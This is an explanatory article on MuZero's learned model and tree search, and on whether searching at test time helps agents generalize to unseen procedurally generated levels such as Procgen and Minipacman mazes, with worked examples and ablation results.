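# Test-time search and the generalization of MuZero agents to unseen levels

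## How a MuZero agent learns and searches

MuZero is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepMind published in 2019. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more of them. A MuZero agent also learns a model of its environment, which it uses to search through possible futures before each move. It searches during training, and usually also when it plays after training.

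When a MuZero agent trained on a few hundred mazes is placed in a new one, searching ahead may help it find the way. Or search may have helped only during training, by producing a network that already picks good moves without looking ahead. Which is true matters to people who build these agents, because search takes most of the computation during play. It also bears on the common hope that an agent with a learned model can reason its way through situations its policy doesn't cover.

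MuZero is old by the field's standards but still serves as a reference point. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses it as the main example of a world model built for planning, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers it alongside other model-based methods.

### The networks

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, define MuZero by three functions, all of them neural networks:

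$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^{k+1}, s^{k+1} = g(s^k, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The encoder $h$ turns the observations up to the present moment $t$, such as screen images, into a hidden state $s^0$, which is an array of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns the next hidden state and a prediction of the action's reward. In $s^k$, the superscript $k$ counts imagined steps from the present, so applying $g$ three times gives a guess at the situation three moves ahead. From any hidden state, whether it came from $h$ or $g$, the function $f$ computes a policy prior $p$ and a value $v$. The policy prior is a direct guess at what to do, given as a probability for each action. The value is an estimate of all future reward from that state, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. At $\gamma = 0.97$, a reward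 23 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

The learned model consists of the encoder, the dynamics network and the reward prediction. The policy prior and the value function are separate, although they take the same hidden states as input. The distinction matters because each of them can fail on a new maze for different reasons.

MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies from its hidden states. The standard algorithm does not train it to predict future images, so a hidden state need not resemble a maze. Schrittwieser and colleagues classify MuZero as a "value equivalent" model, in which the total reward along an imagined path should match the total along the real one, regardless of what the states in between encode.

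MuZero's predecessor AlphaZero (2018) searched with a simulator that followed the true rules of the game. It used the simulator to determine which position follows from a move, which moves are legal, and when the game is over. MuZero uses its networks for all three. It checks for legal moves only at the root of the search, where it can query the environment. Deeper in the search, it relies on the networks having learned not to propose moves that never occurred in training, and an imagined game can continue past its own end. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), which concerns planning against the clock, still depends on a simulator because its search has to roll forward exactly through moves to which the agent has already committed.

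### One simulation of the tree search

MuZero uses a form of Monte-Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the branches that look promising. The root of the tree is the present hidden state $s^0$, the edges are actions, and the nodes below the root are hidden states that the dynamics network has produced. For each edge, the search stores a visit count $N$, a mean return $Q$, and the probability $P$ that the policy prior gave to that action. The search repeats a procedure called a simulation a fixed number of times, and this number is the search budget. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used only 10 in Minipacman, a small maze game.

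A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the search walks down the tree, and at each node it takes the action that maximises the pUCT score (an upper confidence bound with a policy prior built into it):

$$\bar Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

The left-hand term is the mean return that the search has found so far behind action $a$. It is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 using the smallest and largest values in the tree, since one game may give rewards of single points and another of thousands. The right-hand term is an exploration bonus, which is large for actions that the policy prior favours and shrinks as the search visits them. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$. With these values, the logarithm hardly matters in small searches, adding about 0.003 to the 1.25 after 50 visits and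 about 0.04 after 800.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction after nine simulations. "Left" has a prior of 0.6, seven visits and a rescaled return of 0.50; "up" has a prior of 0.3, two visits and a return of 0.45. The bonus for "left" is $1.25 \times 0.6 \times 3/8 = 0.28$, and for "up" it is $1.25 \times 0.3 \times 3/3 = 0.375$. Adding return and bonus gives 0.78 for "left" and 0.83 for "up", so the search tries "up" again although "left" has done slightly better so far. If the prior on "up" were 0.02, its bonus would be only 0.025, and the search would try "left" instead. At small budgets, the prior strongly influences which futures the search examines at all. In training, a little random noise on the prior at the root keeps the search from ignoring neglected actions entirely.

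Selection ends when the search reaches an action it has not yet tried from the current node, and expansion begins. The search calls the dynamics network once to get the reward and the new hidden state $s^l$, where $l$ is the depth of the new node, and the prediction network once to get that state's prior and value. It then adds the node to the tree with all its outgoing edges at $N=0$ and $Q=0$. For the nodes above, it uses stored results. A search with 50 simulations therefore evaluates each of these networks about 50 times per decision, whereas acting directly from the policy prior takes one pass through the encoder and one through the prediction network.

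The new information then travels back to the root in the backup. The search starts from the leaf value, $G^l = v^l$, and works upwards. For each node on the path, at depth $k$, it computes

$$G^k = r^{k+1} + \gamma\, G^{k+1}$$

and folds the result into the running mean of the edge that the path took from that node:

$$Q(s^k,a^k) \leftarrow \frac{N(s^k,a^k)\,Q(s^k,a^k) + G^k}{N(s^k,a^k)+1}, \qquad N(s^k,a^k) \leftarrow N(s^k,a^k)+1$$

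For a path of $l$ steps, the return at the root is the sum of $l$ discounted imagined rewards and the network's value estimate at the leaf, discounted by $\gamma^l$. For example, on a path of three steps with $\gamma = 0.97$, imagined rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and a leaf value of 5, the return is $0.97^2 \times 1 + 0.97^3 \times 5$, or about 5.50, of which 4.56 comes from the leaf value. The leaf value estimates all the reward beyond the edge of the tree, so when the path is short, an error in it changes the return at the root by almost the same amount.

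In single-agent problems, this kind of search converges to the optimal policy as the number of simulations grows. But MuZero searches with a learned model, so the policy it converges to is optimal under that model's rules. Budgets of 10 or 50 simulations are also far from the limit.

### From search results to learning targets

When the budget is spent, the search hands back two results. One is a policy built from the visit counts at the root, whose probabilities add up to 1 and follow the proportion

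$$\pi(a) \propto N(s^0,a)^{1/T}$$

and the other is a search value $\nu$, the average of the root's $Q$ values weighted by those same counts. The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the policy favours the most-visited action. If ten simulations split 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 over five actions, then $T=1$ gives the leading action a probability of 0.6, and $T=0.5$ gives it 0.86. Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered $T$ in Atari from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 over the course of training, so that play became greedier as the networks improved.

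The visit-count policy $\pi$ becomes the training target for the policy prior. If the prior gave that leading action a probability of 0.4 and the search gave it 0.6, training moves the prior towards 0.6. MuZero's learning therefore relies on the assumption that the search policy is, on average, better than the prior it started from. *Finding the Time to Think* calls this scheme expert iteration, with the search as the expert that the network learns to imitate. An improved prior then guides later searches better, and those searches provide better training targets.

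The target for the value function mixes real and estimated reward. With $u$ for the rewards that the environment actually paid,

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

This is an $n$-step return. It adds up $n$ real rewards and then bootstraps, using the search value at the state reached $n$ steps later as an estimate of the remaining rewards. In Atari, $n$ was 10. In board games, the agent could use the final result of the game, so it didn't need to bootstrap.

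A training step draws a moment $t$ from stored games, encodes the observations up to that moment, and then feeds the dynamics network the actions that the agent really took next, five of them in the 2019 experiments. At each imagined step the loss compares the predictions with what happened:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

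The first three terms are the losses for reward, value and policy, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. $K$ is 5. The network never receives observations from after $t$. The model learns how a maze works only to the extent that this helps it predict reward, value and policy a few steps ahead.

A variant called MuZero Reanalyze (spelled Reanalyse in later papers) revisits stored states and reruns the search with the latest networks. The resulting policies serve as targets in 80% of updates. The value target bootstraps from a target network, a copy of the network with recent but more stable parameters, instead of from the search value. The variant also learns from each stored state about twenty times as often, so it needs much less data. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) used this variant for its tests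 on unseen levels, so the search shapes its agents' policy directly but affects their value function only through the actions it picks.

### Three uses of one search

Hamrick and colleagues separate three uses of search in a standard MuZero agent. Search produces the targets from which the networks learn. It also chooses the agent's moves during training, which determines the situations in the stored data, since a stronger agent reaches parts of a game that a weaker one never sees. Finally, it chooses the trained agent's moves at evaluation. Below, training-time search means the first two uses, and test-time search means only the third. Other work calls planning to pick an immediate action "decision-time planning" and planning to improve a policy "background planning".

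An experimenter can switch off each of the search's jobs separately, even though the same code does all of them. An agent can compute its targets by full search and still draw its training moves from the policy prior. A trained agent can also play from the prior without searching, since the prior is a complete policy. When search is used at evaluation, the method of picking a move varies. In *Finding the Time to Think*, the agent takes the most-visited action at the root, whereas Hamrick and colleagues sample from the visit-count policy.

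A full MuZero agent's networks have already learned from search during training, so a good score in a new maze is weak evidence about test-time search, even if an agent without any search does much worse. Anand and colleagues add that learning a model may improve an agent's internal representation of its environment even if the agent never plans with the model, because the network has to capture how situations unfold. To credit test-time search with a result, an experiment has to keep the trained networks the same and vary only how the agent chooses its moves.

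### Levels that the agent has not seen

The original MuZero results do not test generalization to unseen levels. In Atari, the agent trained and played on the same 57 games, and the evaluations varied little except the starting point, either by inserting up to 30 idle moves or by starting from positions in human play. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) criticises this kind of test because agents keep encountering nearly identical states, so a high score may reflect a memorised trajectory as much as a skill.

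Procedural generation builds each level from random choices, so the supply of levels is practically endless and an agent can train on some and be tested on others. Anand and colleagues define a level as a decision problem drawn from a distribution $p$. The agent trains on $n_{\text{train}}$ independent draws, then plays test levels drawn from the same $p$ that do not overlap with the training levels. Generalization is its expected score on the test levels. Generalizing is harder when there are few training levels relative to the breadth of $p$. With very many, the training levels cover the distribution densely, and the test levels contain little that is new.

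The test levels in such a split are held-out levels. The agent has not seen them, but they come from the same generator as its training levels. A shifted level comes from another source, such as a human designer or a generator with different settings. Hamrick and colleagues call these two cases "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution", although other authors use "out-of-distribution" more loosely. Both evaluations are zero-shot, meaning that the networks receive no further training before the agent plays. The rules also stay the same, so walls still block the way and coins still give reward. Only the layout and look of the level change. Anand and colleagues call this procedural generalization and distinguish it from task generalization, in which the reward function is new.

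Cobbe and colleagues introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 small video games with generated levels. A random seed fixes each level, including its layout, its appearance and the starting positions of everything in it (*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2023). Given a seed, the game is deterministic. The agent sees a 64×64 colour image and picks from 15 actions. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes that range from 3×3 to 25×25. In Chaser, which resembles Ms. Pac-Man, the generator builds a maze and then removes walls until no dead ends remain. Other games are shooters and platformers, where quick reactions matter more than route-finding.

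Each game has an easy and a hard mode, which differ in their distribution of levels, so a single hard-mode level can still be trivial. Experimenters usually train on 200 levels in easy mode or 500 in hard mode and test on the full distribution. Those sets are small for training agents that generalize. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that do no planning on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, the agents overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels.

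Because the games use different scoring scales, papers usually report normalised scores, $(R - R_{\min})/(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$, where $R$ is the raw score, $R_{\min}$ is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, and $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best attainable score. In hard-mode Maze, $R_{\min}$ is 4 and $R_{\max}$ is 10, so a raw score of 7 becomes 0.5.

Minipacman is much smaller, a toy version of Ms. Pac-Man with five actions and a 15 by 19 grid. Hamrick and colleagues altered it to use generated mazes. The generator lays out the corridors with Prim's algorithm, a standard method for building mazes, then removes walls at random with probability 0.3 to make the maze easier to move around in. Each maze starts with four pills and an average of two ghosts, and more ghosts appear as the agent clears stages. The ghosts mostly chase the agent but sometimes move at random. MuZero's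 dynamics function is deterministic, so it cannot explicitly represent that randomness.

For the generalization tests, the agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 of these generated mazes. Other mazes from the generator served as held-out levels, and the shifted level was the game's standard maze, hand-designed to resemble the one in Ms. Pac-Man. The standard maze starts with a single ghost, so the shift changes the ghosts as well as the layout and does not simply make the game harder. Agents trained and tested on the standard maze reached a median score of about 499, compared with about 320 for agents trained and tested on generated mazes. Raw scores on the two kinds of maze are therefore not comparable, so Hamrick and colleagues divide each score by that of an agent trained directly on that kind of maze.

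## What search at test time could correct

Test-time search can help on an unseen level only if it finds something the policy prior missed. Search relies on predicted rewards and leaf values, which come from networks trained on other levels, so both may be wrong. Whether search chooses better or worse actions than the prior depends on how these errors combine.

### The error of a backed-up estimate

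Written as one sum, the return that a path of $l$ steps sends to the root is

$$G^0 = \sum_{k=1}^{l}\gamma^{k-1} r^k + \gamma^l v^l$$

Let $\bar r^k$ be the reward that the real level would pay for the same actions, and let $V^*_l$ be the true value of the position they would really lead to, assuming the best possible play from there. Subtracting the true return from the estimate leaves

$$\sum_{k=1}^{l}\gamma^{k-1}\,(r^k-\bar r^k) \;+\; \gamma^l\,(v^l - V^*_l)$$

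The sum collects the reward errors, and the last term is the error at the leaf. The leaf error can arise because the dynamics network predicts the wrong position, so that the value function evaluates a situation that would never occur, or because the value function misestimates the value of a correct position. Using a simulator in the search removes the reward errors and the wrong positions, but not the value function's errors.

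Discounting shrinks errors in the value estimate only slowly. At Minipacman's discount of 0.97, if the estimate is as wrong at the leaf as at the root, three steps of perfect lookahead leave 91% of the error and ten steps leave 74%. Ten simulations can look at most ten steps ahead, because each adds one node, and only if they all extend the same line. Lookahead must therefore help mainly by reaching either a reward, which replaces the estimate, or a position whose value is estimated more accurately than that of the current position.

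An error changes the agent's move only if it differs between actions. Suppose every value estimate on a new level is too high by 2. The estimated returns of two paths of equal length $l$ both rise by $2\gamma^l$, so their order stays the same. For paths of two and six steps, the returns rise by 1.88 and 1.67, which slightly favours the shorter path. The rescaling inside the pUCT score also removes any offset that all the returns share. A value function's score estimates can therefore be far off and still be useful for choosing moves, so its average error on new levels is a weak predictor of how well the agent will play.

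In a maze, though, small differences in value are enough to change which way an agent goes. An agent that steps the wrong way can turn round, so the mistake adds two steps to its path, which lowers the value by about 6% at this discount.

### A junction with two corridors

Take a junction where the cheese lies six steps to the left, pays 10 and ends the level. The right-hand corridor leads nowhere. Going left is worth $0.97^5 \times 10 = 8.59$. Going right and coming back is worth $0.97^7 \times 10 = 8.08$, so the gap between the right move and the wrong one is 0.51. The maze is new to the agent, and its value function is too pessimistic about the cell just left of the junction:

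| Position | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| one step left | 8.85 | 7.6 |
| two steps left | 9.13 | 9.0 |
| one step right | 8.33 | 8.4 |
| two steps right | 8.08 | 8.1 |

Looking one step ahead gives $0.97 \times 7.6 = 7.37$ for left and $0.97 \times 8.4 = 8.15$ for right, so the agent goes the wrong way. Looking two steps down each corridor gives $0.97^2 \times 9.0 = 8.47$ and $0.97^2 \times 8.1 = 7.62$, and the agent goes left. (Paths that double back to the junction change nothing as long as the estimate for the junction itself is below 9.0.)

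Discounting contributed almost nothing to this correction. If the errors two steps out had been as large as the errors one step out, the estimates would have been 7.41 for left and 7.67 for right, and the agent would still have gone right. Two correct steps fixed the decision because they led to a cell where the value function was nearly accurate.

Now suppose that the right-hand corridor ends after two steps in a pocket that resembles the places where the cheese lay in several training mazes, so the value function estimates the pocket at 9.5 when its true value is 8.08. All other estimates are exact. Looking one step ahead gives the right answer, with 8.59 for left against 8.08 for right. Looking two steps ahead gives 8.59 for left and $0.97^2 \times 9.5 = 8.94$ for right, so the extra step of lookahead leads the agent to choose wrongly even with a perfect model. The loss can also exceed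 two steps. Once the agent is in the pocket, staying there appears to be worth $0.97 \times 9.5 = 9.2$, more than leaving, and if the estimate never changes, the agent stays until time runs out and scores nothing.

A search four steps deep avoids the trap, because the right-hand side is then worth at most $0.97^4 \times 9.5 = 8.41$. But an exhaustive search to that depth with five actions has 625 leaves.

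MuZero's search averages the returns behind an action instead of taking the best one, so it is slower both to correct a wrong estimate and to be misled by one. With two visits to each side, the corrected decision has a margin of only 7.92 to 7.88, because the average still includes the bad first estimate. In the maze with the pocket, going right averages 8.51, just below the other side's 8.59, and an estimate of 9.7 for the pocket would have made the search choose right.

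### Why search finds overestimated positions

The pocket is an instance of a general problem. A search that favours high estimates will favour both good positions and positions whose estimates are too high. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in Atari games with Rainbow agents, which learn a value for each action and do not search. They added a lookahead at test time and ran it on the game emulator, so every future position and reward was exact. In many cases the scores fell, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was particularly severe when the agent looked only one step ahead.

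In one frame of Breakout, the ball is dropping and the agent should move left. The agent's own values favour left, but one step into the search tree, the position after "left" has the lowest value, so the lookahead chooses right. Hallak and colleagues explain that the agent had nearly always gone left in such positions during training, so its estimate there was accurate, and it was low because the agent was about to lose. The positions after the other moves were rare in training, and the network overestimated them. Lookahead chose the same move as the agent that supplied its values in only 18% of states in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite.

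Their analysis treats each leaf estimate as the true value plus random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ behind the agent's usual action and a larger $\sigma_e$ behind the others. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of several is too high on average. If five leaves have the same true value and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by about 1.16. With 25 leaves, the excess is about 1.97. The noisier branches get the larger bonus, and for $A$ actions and a tree of depth $d$ the difference is approximately

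$$\gamma^d\left[\sqrt{2\log A}\,\big(\sigma_e\sqrt d-\sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_e-\sigma_o)\right]$$

The bracket grows with depth while $\gamma^d$ shrinks. At a discount of 0.97, their product keeps rising until the tree is more than fifteen steps deep, so moderately deeper search makes this bias worse. Hallak and colleagues subtracted it from the unfamiliar branches, estimating the noise from the mismatch between each value and the reward and value that followed it. With this correction, scores rose with depth, and in several games they were more than double those of the original agent. The emulator had therefore provided useful information, which the noise obscured when the lookahead was uncorrected.

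Two things limit how far this carries over. The derivation assumes a worst case in which rewards inside the tree don't help tell good branches from bad ones. The agents also played games they had trained on, where only their usual path was familiar. On an unseen level, the usual path may be unfamiliar too. The bias towards unfamiliar branches would then shrink, because $\sigma_o$ moves closer to $\sigma_e$, but all the estimates would be noisier, and a gap as small as the 0.51 at the junction would be hard to detect.

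MuZero also has a safeguard that this lookahead lacked, a policy prior that steers simulations away from moves the agent rarely makes. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that ignores the prior, performance collapsed even with a simulator. They attribute the collapse to value errors on unlikely actions.

### When the imagined steps are wrong

Everything so far assumed correct imagined steps. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, prove a bound that includes both kinds of error. Let an agent look $H$ steps ahead in a learned model, add a value estimate at the end, and take the best action it finds. Up to a factor that depends only on $\gamma$ and $H$, it falls short of optimal play by at most

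$$C(\epsilon_m,H,\gamma) + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H\epsilon_v, \qquad C = R_{\max}\,\epsilon_m\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + \gamma^H H\,\epsilon_m V_{\max}$$

Here $\epsilon_v$ is the value function's largest error at any state, $\epsilon_m$ bounds the model's error in predicting one step, and $\epsilon_p$ is the agent's loss from imperfect search. $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the largest possible reward and value. Looking further ahead shrinks the value term, which is multiplied by $\gamma^H$ as in the decomposition above, but the model term has factors of $t$ and $H$ because errors accumulate along the path. At a discount of 0.97, $H\gamma^H$ keeps growing until $H$ is about 33.

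*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) contains a simpler version of the same effect. It shows that if the model's predicted distribution over next states is off by at most $\epsilon_P$ per step, the value computed with the model over $H$ steps is off by at most $\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\epsilon_P$. That bound is $45\epsilon_P$ for ten steps and $190\epsilon_P$ for twenty. These are worst cases, and a real model's errors may partly cancel.

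Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when the value function's error is larger than the model's, and they expect this to be the case when training data are scarce. There is good reason to expect it on unseen mazes too. The rules of movement are local and the same in every maze, so a network that has learned that walls block the agent and open cells let it through could apply this anywhere. The value of a cell, however, depends on the whole layout, which changes from maze to maze. On a new level, the value error $\epsilon_v$ might therefore rise sharply while the model error $\epsilon_m$ stays small, and search would then help a lot.

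The weak point is the assumption that MuZero's dynamics network has learned the local rule. A network trained on a few mazes can predict reward, value and policy by memorising where things are. On unseen mazes, $\epsilon_m$ then rises sharply along with $\epsilon_v$, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the search.

### How strongly the prior holds the search back

The bound treats the search as a maximisation over all action sequences, apart from the allowance $\epsilon_p$. MuZero's search is far from that, because the policy prior decides where most simulations go. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found a compact description of what it does. They show that the visit counts at a node approximate the policy $\bar\pi$ that solves

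$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\Big[\sum_a q_a\,y_a - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(p, y)\Big], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt N}{|\mathcal A|+N}$$

The $q_a$ are the returns that the search has found, $p$ is the policy prior, $N$ is the number of simulations through the node and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The search thus picks a policy with a high return and pays a penalty for moving away from the prior, and $\lambda_N$ sets the size of the penalty. The solution has the form

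$$\bar\pi_a = \lambda_N\,\frac{p_a}{\alpha - q_a}$$

where the number $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The penalty weakens as the budget grows. With $c = 1.25$ and five actions, $\lambda_N$ is 0.208 at 25 simulations and 0.050 at 625, roughly a fourfold drop. To see what this does, suppose the prior gives 0.8 to action A and 0.05 to each of the other four. The search finds rescaled returns of 0.5 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for the rest. If these returns stay fixed as the budget grows, the formula gives:

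| Simulations | $\lambda_N$ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.264 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.208 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 125 | 0.108 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 625 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

If the prior is wrong and the estimated returns are right, B is the better move. A search with 25 simulations estimates a higher return for B but still mostly chooses another move, while a search with 625 chooses B. If B instead leads to the overvalued pocket, the 600 extra simulations cause an agent that mostly played the right move to enter the dead end. The table is identical in both cases. A larger budget makes the decision depend less on the prior and more on the value function and the learned model, which helps only if they are more reliable than the prior on the new level.

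Visit counts are also coarse at small budgets. Grill and colleagues bound the largest gap between the visit distribution and the formula by $(|\mathcal A|-1)/(|\mathcal A|+N)$, assuming that $\bar\pi$ stays constant during the search. For five actions, the bound is 0.27 at 10 simulations and under 0.01 at 625. If a search first finds the cheese on its last simulation, the cheese gets only one visit, and the agent will probably go elsewhere. In Ms. Pacman, Grill and colleagues replaced the counts with the exact solution. This helped a good deal at 5 simulations, but most of the gain came from using the solution as the learning target, and using it to choose actions or guide the search added little. At 50 simulations, acting on the exact solution made no noticeable difference. These agents played the game they had trained on, so the results are only weak evidence about unseen levels.

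The prior's strong influence on the search also has a benefit. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that the learned model is less accurate for action sequences the agent rarely takes, and that the prior keeps the search among sequences where the model is more accurate. Weakening the prior to reduce the effect of its mistakes therefore exposes the search to more of the model's mistakes.

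### One encoder for everything

In MuZero, the errors of the three components share a source, because everything in the tree starts from the encoder's hidden state $s^0$ and Schrittwieser and colleagues train all the networks jointly. The arguments above instead treat these errors as separate, so that a good model could make up for a bad value function.

Suppose an unfamiliar wall texture causes the encoder to represent an open doorway as a wall. The dynamics network then predicts that walking into the doorway leaves the agent where it was. The value function treats the near side of the doorway as far from the cheese, because the hidden state contains no shortcut. The policy prior gives the move a low probability, so the search seldom tries it. When it does, the model returns the agent to the same cell, and the move still looks bad. More simulations repeat the error because the search never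 checks its predictions against the screen. The decomposition still holds, but its terms all err in the same direction.

This argument is based on the architecture, and there are reasons to doubt that it matters much in practice. The prior and the value function may depend on different features of the hidden state, so an error in one feature can affect only one of them. Many errors also have nothing to do with perception. The encoder may represent a maze perfectly while the value function misjudges a long route through it, and search could correct that misjudgment. The agent also gets a new image after every real move, so the encoder may recognize the doorway from one cell closer.

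One test of the argument is to replace the learned model with a simulator. If shared errors dominate, this should help less than expected from the model's own error rate, because the value function and the prior would still depend on the encoder. Another test is to improve the encoder through training, for example with a self-supervised loss, which should improve play on new levels even with the search unchanged.

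### What each explanation predicts

Hamrick and colleagues began with the hypothesis that planning with a good model can improve zero-shot generalization. The rival explanation is that search helps mainly during training. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested something like this for Atari in 2019. Their trained agent played well from its policy alone, which they took as a sign that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. Both explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about how much search at test time should help.

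If search repairs errors while the agent plays, then switching it off in a trained agent should hurt performance more on unseen levels than on familiar ones, because the policy prior makes more mistakes there. Raising the search budget above the one used in training should help on unseen levels until model errors outweigh the benefit, and replacing the learned model with a simulator should let larger budgets keep helping. Search should help most in agents trained on few levels, provided their value functions are still accurate for some of the states it can reach.

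If search mainly improves training, switching it off at test time should lower scores only slightly, on both training levels and unseen ones. Removing it from training should lower them much more, even if the agent searches at test time. Running extra simulations at test time should leave scores unchanged or lower them. Scores on unseen levels should depend on the quality of the prior and the value function, and therefore on the number and variety of training levels.

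He and colleagues point out that planning can add little to a policy that has already converged to the best one, so search that doesn't improve play on familiar levels is compatible with either explanation. The informative case is an unseen level on which the prior alone performs badly. If an agent there searches with a simulator instead of the learned model, has a large budget, and still falls well short of an agent trained on that kind of level, the learned model is not the cause of the gap, and the remaining errors are in the value function and the prior.

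## Switching search off in training and at test time

If search mainly improves training, a trained agent should perform almost as well when it stops searching. Hamrick and colleagues tested this in 2020 by disabling search in one of its uses at a time. Without search, the trained agent performed only slightly worse on most of their tasks, but much worse on two.

### Five variants of one agent

The experiment covers eight tasks. Minipacman uses generated mazes, and Ms. Pacman and Hero are Atari games. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Go is played on a 9x9 board against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level. The other three tasks involve simulated bodies. Acrobot is a double pendulum that the agent must balance upright for sparse rewards, Cheetah has to run, and Humanoid has to stand. The search budget was 10 simulations in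 Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 elsewhere. Hamrick and colleagues trained each variant with ten random seeds per task, for a total of 400 runs.

The variants combine two kinds of search. Full tree search is the search used in ordinary MuZero, with no depth limit. One-step search looks only one imagined action ahead, so it scores each action by the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An agent that acts without search samples its actions from the policy prior.

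| Variant | Learning targets from | Training moves from | Test moves from | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one-step search | policy prior | policy prior | 46.7 |
| Learn | full tree | policy prior | policy prior | 68.5 |
| Data | one-step search | full tree | policy prior | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | full tree | full tree | policy prior | 90.3 |
| Learn+Data+Eval | full tree | full tree | full tree | 100 |

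On this scale, an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100. Using the full tree for either of its two roles in training raises the median score by about 20 points. Using it for both raises the median by 44 points, and searching at test time as well adds the remaining 10.

Only the last two rows isolate test-time search, because those two agents train in the same way and differ only in how they choose moves at evaluation. In a separate check on the finished agents, excluding Go, switching search off lowered performance by 7.4 points, which roughly agrees with the difference between those rows.

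### Results by task

The first three columns of numbers use the normalised scale. The last two give raw scores for Learn+Data and for full MuZero, with the worst and best seeds in brackets. Scores are the share of games won in Go and the share of puzzles solved in Sokoban.

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data | No search at test time | Search at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 203 (139–291) | 620 (591–633) |
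| 9x9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 0.40 (0.34–0.44) | 0.72 (0.70–0.77) |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 692 (426–800) | 788 (712–863) |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 0.85 (0.77–0.88) | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 41,960 (33,780–49,256) | 45,347 (41,840–50,584) |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 840 (592–897) | 886 (868–905) |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | 300 (298–302) | 310 (304–319) |
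| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | 29,970 (14,059–37,245) | 29,917 (16,105–37,181) |

Test-time search triples the score in Acrobot and takes the agent in Go from losing most of its games to winning most of them. The median Learn+Data score of 90.3 does not reflect these gains, because it is the midpoint between the Sokoban and Ms. Pacman scores and would be the same if Acrobot and Go had scored zero. The mean of the eight Learn+Data scores is 81, which would put the gain from test-time search at 19 points instead of 10.

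Search cuts the agent's failure rate on Sokoban puzzles from 15% to 3%, although this gain also looks modest on the normalised scale. In Minipacman the gain is only 3%, but the worst seed with search beat the best seed without it. In the remaining four tasks, scores with and without search overlap across seeds, and in Hero the gain is negligible.

The training columns vary just as much. In Sokoban, the agent that trained on one-step targets and used search only to choose its training moves never learned to solve a puzzle. In Acrobot, by contrast, the agent that learned from full tree search but drew its training moves from the policy prior scored nothing, probably because it seldom reached a reward.

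In Minipacman, the only maze game with generated levels, the Data variant scored about 325 and full MuZero about 310, even though Data neither learned from deep search nor used any search at test time. This is surprising if deep lookahead matters in mazes. Full-depth learning targets seem to have slightly hurt performance.

### How much search the training needs

Hamrick and colleagues also varied the search used in training, then scored the policy prior without search at test time. Limiting the tree to two steps still gave reasonable results in every task, including Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in Acrobot, Ms. Pacman, Sokoban and especially Go. In Minipacman, deeper trees tended to go with lower scores (correlation −0.88).

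A simplified version of the search balances exploration against exploitation only at the root, and below the root it samples moves from the prior. This did not measurably reduce performance outside Go. The number of simulations mattered more. Using more simulations per move in training strengthened the prior in all eight tasks, though in many of them too many simulations made results worse. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move were enough for the agent to learn well.

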